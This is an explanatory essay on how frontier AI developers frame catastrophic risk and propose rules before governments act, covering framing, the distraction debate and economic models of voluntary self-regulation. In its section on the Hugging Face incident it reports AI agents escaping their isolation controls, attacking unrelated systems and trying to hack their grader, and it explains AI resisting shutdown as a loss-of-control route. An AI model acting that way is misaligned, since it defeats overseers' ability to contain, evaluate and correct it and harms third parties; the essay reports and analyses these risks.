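# How AI developers define catastrophic risk and propose rules before governments act

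## What it means for a developer to govern ahead of the state

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since about 2019, some of them have published accounts of how their own products could cause mass harm, promised to run certain tests before releasing those products, and drafted rules that governments might adopt. They did much of this before any legislature had passed a binding rule on the subject. Anticipatory governance by developers is their effort to define the risks of AI, and to propose or adopt rules for them, before binding regulation exists.

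A company can govern ahead of the state in three ways, each possible without the others. It can name a risk, as OpenAI did in February 2019 when it announced its language model GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. It can commit itself to rules, usually through a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Or it can propose rules for the whole industry. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework and offered it to legislators as a template for federal, state or international law.

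Warnings, promises and proposed laws burden different parties. A warning puts little at risk beyond its author's reputation, and later events may or may not bear it out. A promise about a company's own conduct may be hard to keep, but the company can usually rewrite it. A proposed law, once enacted, also binds competitors, including companies that do not exist yet. So a firm's honesty about a risk does not show that its preferred law is good. CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks provides a small example. Only Anthropic's proposal lacked measures to protect model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, an omission CSIS finds surprising. Anthropic's own safety policy did contain such measures, so on this point the company asked less of the industry than of itself. This may not reflect a wish for less safety, since CSIS interprets the less prescriptive approach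 of industry texts as a preference for flexibility.

### The older idea in science policy

The term "anticipatory governance" comes from the study of nanotechnology, where most of the people doing the anticipating were not selling the product. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, found hardly any use of the phrase before 2001 but thought it probably descended from the futurist Alvin Toffler's "anticipatory democracy".

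The capacity includes foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means setting out several plausible futures for people to debate. Guston insists that this is not prediction; he traces "anticipation" to Latin roots for taking something into possession beforehand, which makes it closer to preparedness than to forecasting. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. Integration has social scientists work alongside the engineers. In Guston's view, none of these is very effective alone, because a public forum needs scenarios to discuss and researchers in the laboratory need to know what its participants concluded.

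Guston's university centre tried all this out. In spring 2008 it ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which lay people at six places across the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. It also held a scenario workshop with a laboratory designing a table-top device to find early signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva, and the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result. The effort had public authority behind it, since a 2003 statute required regular public input into decisions about nanotechnology research and the National Science Foundation gave the centre $6.2 million over five years.

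Guston's concept leaves room for companies. Governance, in this usage, is wider than government and covers everything between going ahead with a technology and banning it, including licences, liability, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. A frontier safety framework would fit on that list. But most other parts of the concept change when the firm to be regulated does the foreseeing. The firm can see further than a citizens' panel could because it has the unreleased models. It also has a stake in which future the public comes to expect, since different futures recommend different laws and some of those laws would cost it more. Guston wanted many futures considered, but a company arguing for a particular agency has reason to promote one. Nothing obliges the company to consult the public between the forecast and the proposal. It is plainly better placed to act, however, because it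 can apply a new rule to its next model at once, whereas Guston's centre could research and demonstrate methods but had no power to put them into effect.

Guston later answered critics of the idea in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). They had objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked so closely with the scientists became complicit in their hubris. The first two objections are much weaker when applied to frontier AI, because people use the products and have views on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The objection about complicity is considerably stronger, because people inside the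 company that builds the technology now do the governing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the standard account of the difficulty of choosing between acting early and waiting. While a technology is young, its makers and governments can change its course easily, but nobody knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are plain, investments and habits have grown up around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, generalises the point. Controlling a risk requires knowledge of what would reduce it and the ability to intervene, which depends on technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Conditions that make it easier to gain that knowledge often make it harder to intervene.

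In the book, Collingridge advised choosing decisions that can be corrected later and keeping the technology itself flexible; he did not conclude that control is hopeless. Later writers tend to leave out this advice. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite Collingridge more often than they engage with his arguments.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. If governments respond too soon, ineffective policies become entrenched, but if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. This dilemma provides the best argument for developers speaking first. AI is easiest to steer early on, when the companies hold the earliest information, and governments that wait for public evidence will get it when steering has become harder. If that is right, it would be worse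 for companies to stay silent than to speak out of self-interest.

The argument is weaker for the kind of ignorance Collingridge described, which was about what a technology does to a society once millions of people depend on it. A developer knows what its model can do in a test, but it has much less of a head start on that question. Rules, like technologies, can also become hard to change. A definition drafted early to match one company's test procedures may stay in a statute long after the tests have changed. Reviewing definitions regularly is a modest way to apply Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would have officials recommend every year whether its key definitions need updating, and California's law has a similar requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

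### Lobbying, self-regulation and co-regulation

A developer that governs ahead of the state writes the first draft of the rules itself, sometimes before any bill exists. In ordinary lobbying, a legislator usually drafts a bill and companies then press for changes. For example, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's legislature weakened SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, after lobbying by the technology industry. The same company may draft its own rules and lobby over a legislator's bill in the same year.

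Industry self-regulation means companies making rules for their own conduct without a statute behind them. It is a form of what *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls soft law: standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles, as opposed to the hard law of legislatures and agencies. For example, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Governments convened the summit, but breaking the commitments carried no legal penalty. Self-regulation overlaps with anticipatory governance where developers bind themselves, but it does not include designing an agency to supervise competitors, and it can continue for decades alongside settled law.

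In co-regulation, a statute imposes the duty, the company supplies the content and a public body checks the result. Under the final version of SB 53, for example, large developers must publish a safety framework of their own design, and the state can penalise them for departing from it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. That objection seems sound for California, and Illinois has since addressed it by requiring audits.

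A single document can fall into each of these categories in turn. A company may write a safety framework for itself, recommend the format to legislators, and later see that format written into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. At least two explanations would fit the same statutes. The companies may have learned by trial what was workable, or their practice may have limited what legislators would consider, which political scientists call agenda-setting.

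### Two meanings of "pre-empt"

Writers on AI policy use "pre-empt" in two largely unrelated senses. A company can act voluntarily to reduce demand for a binding rule, or a federal law can displace the laws of US states, which is called federal preemption. It is best to call the first "forestalling a law" and keep "preemption" for the second.

Events in the spring of 2026 show what forestalling a mandate might look like, and how hard it is to prove. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The executive order issued in June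 made participation voluntary. This sequence, which CSIS reports, is consistent with the companies' cooperation having lowered the demand for a mandate, but also with the administration having disliked mandates anyway.

The clearest current example of federal preemption is the draft Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Preemption does not determine how strict the federal rules are. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the same draft would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months, which California does not require.

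### Timeline, and the rules now in force

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- 2023: OpenAI advocates licensing of powerful models.
- May 2024: Twenty AI companies sign the Seoul commitments. The European Union enacts its AI Act the following month.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- July 2025: Anthropic publishes its transparency framework. The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
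- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Eight days later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York approves the RAISE Act, on condition of amendments.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
- September 2026: AI companies sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.
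- December 2026: Three members of the House of Representatives move to form a caucus on AI safety.

Whether a developer is still ahead of the state now depends on the government in question. The European Union has already acted. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and CSIS judges that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law. California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) records. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin the same day, and its safety framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,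 2026) reports that the three state laws share a compute threshold of 10^26 training operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some details differ. Incident reports, for example, are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. No federal statute imposes comparable safety duties. The June 2026 order, the CAISI agreements and the White House Accord are all voluntary, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the Great American AI Act. Pritzker blamed the federal gap on politicians "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The federal government can still use older powers to bind a developer almost immediately. On 12 June 2026 it used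 an export control directive to block access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

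## How developers define catastrophic risk

Developers propose rules to fit the dangers they describe. In debates about AI, catastrophic risk usually means large-scale harm from AI-aided cyberattacks, from weapons that could kill great numbers of people, or from humans losing control of AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. It suggests reserving "existential" for human extinction. This distinction is useful because much of what developers now warn about would be terrible without coming near extinction.

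Some of these harms would come from misuse. An AI system can supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones.

Loss of control could begin with a capable AI system whose goal differs slightly from the intended one, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown or correction. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, could then widen the gap in ability between the system and the people trying to correct it.

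### Framing

A company's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't determine how it will present the danger to a legislator. The political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting, highlighting and connecting some facets of an issue to promote a particular interpretation, evaluation or solution. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies that definition to AI companies. For Entman, a full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A frame can be accurate in every detail and still influence what its audience concludes. Two people may agree on all the facts of a road accident, but if one blames the driver and the other blames the junction, they may want different things from the council.

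In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, treat the statement as a prominent expression of the fear that AI could escape human control. It contains two of the four elements in Entman's definition of a frame, a problem and a judgement, but the signatories did not say what would cause the extinction or how to prevent it.

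The gaps probably made the statement easier to sign. Academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society also signed it, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, and such a varied group would probably not have agreed on how to design a regulator. The gaps also let the executives propose a cause and a remedy later.

### From extinction to China to self-improvement

By March 2025 the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was preparing an AI Action Plan. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting the president's aim of "global dominance" in AI, and soon described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States. NBC Chicago reported that the company emphasised speed and light regulation. OpenAI presented the problem as the possibility that China would win, and the remedy as less regulation of American companies. In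 October Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, began another submission with America's lead in AI.

The companies' policies differed even though they shared a rival. According to Just Security, Google asked that new export rules, particularly the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, avoid "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, which include Google.

In June 2026 the emphasis shifted again, to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, reports early signs of it in existing systems and suggests that it may become the defining problem of frontier safety in the coming decade. OpenAI expects self-improvement to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations, and notes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. OpenAI is still concerned with China, but it now describes America's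 lead in computing power as a safety strategy as well as an economic one, so its 2025 remedy also applies to self-improvement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest version of the new framing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments had persuaded him that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, he writes, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

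Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. His judgement is that companies must put "prudence over profit", and he would have them slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. The remedy has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
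2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

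Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, but his support for slowing AI is more recent. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In an earlier essay, from June 2026, he had explained why Anthropic's policy requests were once cautious. He said that when AI looked like another consumer app, few policymakers would accept much regulation, so Anthropic and other safety advocates asked for measures that kept options open or gave the world better information. This is a company's own account of its past motives, written afterwards, but it is consistent with the transparency framework Anthropic published in 2025.

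The 2025 submissions suggest that developers partly tailor what they say to each administration, since anyone answering a government's request for proposals will borrow its vocabulary. But the technology changed as well. OpenAI stressed self-improvement in early June, before the Hugging Face incident, so it was not reacting to the incident. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House, and both the evidence and the political mood had shifted. The documents alone are not enough to separate these influences.

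### One incident, several frames

The Hugging Face incident is an unusually clear example of framing, because people who agree on most of the facts have drawn very different lessons from it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although, by OpenAI's account, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI wants stronger security standards across the industry. It also wants cyber defenders to have advanced AI during what it calls a "defender's window", a period in which AI may give them a temporary advantage. Giving defenders advanced AI may be good advice, but it would also increase the use of OpenAI's kind of product.

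A competitor's swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warns against treating the incident as one company's failure and says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. He sees the competitor's incident as a reason to slow down every frontier developer.

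In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) attribute the trouble to how companies ran their experiments. They describe testing procedures that were dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm, and mention the attack on Hugging Face and others on government websites in Australia and the United States. They agree with the developers that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, remains unsolved. But a company is responsible for an unsafe experiment it runs in a way that it isn't for events it can't control, so they want legal controls on the development process itself.

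*Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) argues that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman talk as if they were passive witnesses to an inevitable danger that someone else should prevent. This criticism only partly fits Amodei's essay, because he made a commitment on Anthropic's behalf without waiting for anyone else. It applies more strongly to the race to the bottom, because Anthropic is one of the companies competing in it.

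### What the usual list leaves out

OpenAI's blueprint proposes writing the usual list of risks into federal law. Companies would have to evaluate their models for risks from cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, misalignment and loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The law would displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI gives youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education as examples of what the states should keep. Discrimination, privacy, fraud and working conditions are on neither list, although states could still legislate on them.

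Governments have drawn up longer lists of AI risks than developers have. Biden's executive order lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, workers losing their jobs or their power, weaker competition, and risks to national security (Federal Register, 2023).

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a harm that tests designed for catastrophes can miss. Suppose an automated system rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with race or gender, although the software has not malfunctioned or been hacked. The applicant would have to prove discrimination, but if the system gives no reasons, she has no evidence. Deepak P. would want to see the source code, the training data, the objectives the developer built in, and a justification for each decision. A company can report its results on bioweapons risk to a government without disclosing any of these.

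He also argues that talk of AI safety had already pushed the European Union's AI Act away from protecting people. His evidence is thin, consisting largely of a change in wording between a 2021 draft and a 2023 press release.

Developers do discuss some of the missing subjects elsewhere. They have tended to cover AI's effect on work in separate papers from their draft rules on safety. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper on industrial policy that floated tax reform and a four-day working week, and proposals from Anthropic for audits of AI's effect on jobs. Amodei's September essay does include economic disruption among its risks, but his three steps address it only to the extent that slower progress gives people longer to adjust.

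One argument for the short list is that discrimination and fraud are already illegal, whereas no older law deals with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. This argument has merit, but Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think that relying on old laws is the problem. They compare it to technical debt, the extra work that builds up when programmers take shortcuts. Congress never dealt with the problems of data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, so a new law for frontier models would rest on the unregulated markets that AI systems depend on.

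Catastrophes and everyday harms may also be less distinct than they appear in the lists. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social effects of existing AI could magnify other threats to humanity. If so, a government that looked only at extreme cases would miss some of their causes.

Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under Biden, raised a related concern about the June 2026 executive order, which invites companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In an NPR interview (KALW, *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, 2026), she called the order a step in the right direction. But the government would rely on companies to bring forward the models they considered most risky. Officials would measure catastrophic risks against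 classified benchmarks, and the public would learn nothing about the results, "even at a high level". Nelson doubted that this would achieve more than Anthropic had already done by voluntarily releasing Mythos slowly. The government could therefore adopt the companies' judgement about what is dangerous without outsiders being able to check it.

### The distraction argument

Many critics think that the short list does active harm. Their argument has three premises:

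1. Lawmakers, regulators and the public have limited attention.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes some of it away from harms that AI already causes.
3. AI companies gain from this, because it weakens the demand for rules on their present business.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to dispute it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a milder warning from the UK House of Lords that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. Barrett calls the executives' warnings a misdirection.

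A legislature's attention is plausibly limited, because it has only so many committee hours. Public worry is less obviously limited, since a person can become more anxious about everything at once. So it matters a great deal whether the critics mean the attention of legislators or of the public.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first and third experiments had 3,000 and 4,800 participants in the United States, and the second had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control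 group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about the public. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the later increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

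One result does point towards distraction from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which was not significant. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement in a category, rather than just one as in the earlier experiments. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

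The study gives good reason to doubt that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as a complete refutation of the distraction claim. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

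Participants using a rating scale can also give two dangers the same high score, whereas legislators have limited hearing time to divide between bills. The experiments did not involve lawmakers, and they measured reactions to a few headlines read in one sitting, which is very different from years of meetings with company representatives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A better test for lawmakers would follow the same committees over time to see whether hearings on discrimination or privacy became rarer after developers' warnings than they would otherwise have been.

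Swoboda and colleagues use examples to examine whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts politicians from other AI harms, and they judge the claim that it does largely unsupported. They note that Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, and that Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud. The examples show that politicians can attend to both subjects, but some are out of date, since Newsom signed a catastrophic-risk law in 2025 and Trump revoked Biden's order. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not quite neutral.

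Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frightening lawmakers is a sensible way for companies to avoid regulation, and observe that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* suggests an answer to this objection. It describes how a government was persuaded to follow industry expertise on AI safety, and how large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047, even though the bill would have required only basic documentation and review from the largest developers. Warning of catastrophe may do a company little harm as long as the resulting rules stay voluntary. However, some of the companies that opposed the bill had not given such warnings, so the episode cannot prove a common strategy.

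*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, whereas talk of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. This makes extinction talk a weak distraction, since it does not hold people's attention well, but a company that wanted to sound responsible without provoking a popular campaign might still prefer it.

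### Safety techniques as a way to resist oversight

The distraction argument concerns what companies talk about, but Yew and Judge look at the technology they build, and argue that safety and privacy techniques can protect a company from regulation even when the techniques work. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described file-sharing software as a tool for reducing the burden of copyright law on the software's users. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes an existing law harder to apply, from change, which alters the law itself, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge extend the idea of change to technology.

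Their examples of avoidance involve data. For instance, a company that trains a model on synthetic data, generated by software to resemble real records, can argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person.

Frontier safety frameworks rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers call evaluations. According to Yew and Judge, companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to justify relying on their own frameworks, but the science of testing as too young for binding law. In his 2024 response to SB 1047, for instance, Amodei cited the "nascency" of the field as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early." In their account, companies then fund more research on evaluations, which makes voluntary frameworks look more scientific and postpones binding law again. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled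 fire to deprive a larger one of fuel.

Some developers use AI systems to judge and correct the outputs of other AI systems. Yew and Judge argue that publicity about automatic safety can hide the human workers the process still depends on, and can make it harder to say who is liable when it fails. In European Parliament documents, they found the claim that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, "ensures" that the model follows its rules. Officials had mistaken a design goal for a result, since no training method yet does that reliably.

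Yew and Judge look for a technique's effect on regulation, whatever its designers intended, and do not argue that the techniques fail. They show companies citing the immaturity of the science against particular bills, but they do not show that any legislature would otherwise have passed a stricter law. The two claims about evaluations also do not strictly contradict each other, because a test for one dangerous skill can be sound while the field as a whole remains immature.

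Later evidence is mixed. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo compulsory evaluation by CAISI before public release, which goes beyond voluntary testing. But CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, so the company would still decide whether to release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines this limit closely.

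*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies gain influence by submitting more evidence than others in public comments. It does not contradict Yew and Judge's main claim, because a company can use its technical knowledge to shape what regulators regard as a proper safety test without citing any papers in a comment.

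### A risk can be real and useful

The risks might be real even if every suspicion about motive were correct, because the sincerity of a warning does not change what a model can do. The Hugging Face incident did not depend on anyone's public relations, and it reflected badly on the company that had warned of such things. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong. Barrett, who distrusts the executives, mentions a report by Anthropic on criminals and state-backed groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Many people with no shares in an AI company also signed the 2023 statement.

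This reply works better for each item on the developers' list than for the list as a whole. A legislator could find every item on OpenAI's list sound and still learn nothing about Deepak P.'s rejected job applicant. A company has most reason to publicise risks that are both real and useful to it, and less reason to publicise equally real risks that would expose it to lawsuits or make its existing products more expensive.

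## When voluntary restraint heads off a law

A company that has admitted a danger can reduce the demand for a law by dealing with part of the danger itself. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American home appliance makers' association, once advised his industry "to move faster than the government". Economists later worked out when this succeeds and who gains from it, mostly by studying pollution.

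### The model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a game between companies that pollute and consumers who buy their goods but dislike the pollution. It has three stages:

1. The companies choose how much pollution control to install voluntarily. They can choose none, but they cannot remove it later.
2. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the government may require further control on top of the voluntary amount.
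3. The companies decide how much to produce, at a cost that depends on the total amount of control.

Campaigning is expensive for consumers even before they lobby anyone. They have to find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a position. Each of them is also tempted to leave the work to the others. The companies are few and already know roughly what a rule would cost them, so the model sets their organising costs at zero. (The idea that such costs shape regulation comes from the economist George Stigler.)

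A law is therefore worth less to consumers than the benefits it brings, because they must pay to get it. The companies can offer something weaker than the law and still leave consumers with no reason to fight. Let V be the amount of voluntary control, Z(V) the total control after a campaign, m(V) a consumer's spending on lobbying, and f a consumer's share of the organising costs. If U is the value a consumer puts on a given level of control, after allowing for higher prices, consumers stay at home when

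U(V) ≥ U(Z(V)) − m(V) − f

Companies that want to prevent a campaign choose the smallest V that meets this condition, since anything more would cost them money for nothing.

Voluntary pollution control also changes the lobbying that would follow if consumers campaigned anyway. Consumers with cleaner air have less to gain from further control, so they lobby less. The companies lobby harder, because each further cut costs more than the last. The government then requires less control, but its requirement falls by less than the amount the companies control voluntarily, so total control is higher than it would have been without voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues prove this for cases in which one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

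### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 60 to the public and that campaigning for it costs 25. The public would gain 35 by campaigning, so companies can remove the motive by offering voluntary restraint worth 35. They would need to offer only 20 if campaigning cost 40, but 50 if it cost 10. If it cost 60 or more, nobody would campaign, and the companies wouldn't need to offer anything.

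In this simple version, the public gets 35 whether it campaigns or not, and the companies keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. The public does better in the full model because the companies cannot undo their restraint, so a campaign would add to it. Suppose every 10 units of restraint raise the total after a campaign by 3. The public then compares restraint of R with 60 + 0.3R − 25, and the two are equal when R is 50. A campaign would then raise the total to 75, but the public would spend 25 on it and be left with the same 50.

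The public now has 50, whereas it would have been left with 35 if it had campaigned against companies that had done nothing. The companies provide 50 instead of 60 and save their lobbying costs. Both sides are better off, although there is less control than the law would have required.

The companies will restrain themselves only until it costs them as much as the law and the political fight combined. If each unit of restraint costs them 1, the fight costs 5 and the law costs 60, they will accept at most 65 units of restraint to avoid the law.

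| Cost of campaigning | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | What the companies do | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 39 | 30 | Restrain themselves | 30 |
| 25 | 50 | Restrain themselves | 50 |
| 18 | 60 | Restrain themselves | 60 |
| 11 | 70 | Offer nothing and fight the law | 49 |

Lower campaigning costs help the public until they fall so far that companies stop restraining themselves to head off a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments can harm consumers by funding advocates for them. In some versions of the model, however, companies restrain themselves no matter how low the costs are.

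The claim that everyone gains from voluntary restraint is relative to the political fight it replaces, not to the best possible law. When consumers outnumber companies, that fight produces too little pollution control because consumers leave the lobbying to one another. Voluntary restraint can produce even less. In the example, when a campaign costs 39, the public gets half the control that the law would have given it.

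Companies also face a free-rider problem, because restraint protects them all and each would rather leave it to the others. They still show some restraint when a single company's contribution decides whether the public campaigns for a law, but less than if they acted together. Maxwell and colleagues therefore recommend that competition law let an industry agree on pollution limits. The same argument could support Amodei's proposal for agreed limits on AI progress.

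### A test on toxic releases

In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. The first figures, for 1987, became public in June 1989. In a 1998 working paper, Maxwell and colleagues examined 17 of these chemicals. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. If fear of regulation was the reason, states with stronger environmental lobbies should have had cleaner factories.

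They measured the strength of the lobby by membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and compared it with toxic releases per dollar of goods shipped by the seven main polluting industries. People who care about the environment may choose to live in clean states, which would also make membership higher where releases are lower. So the researchers predicted each state's membership from traits such as education and voting, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure.

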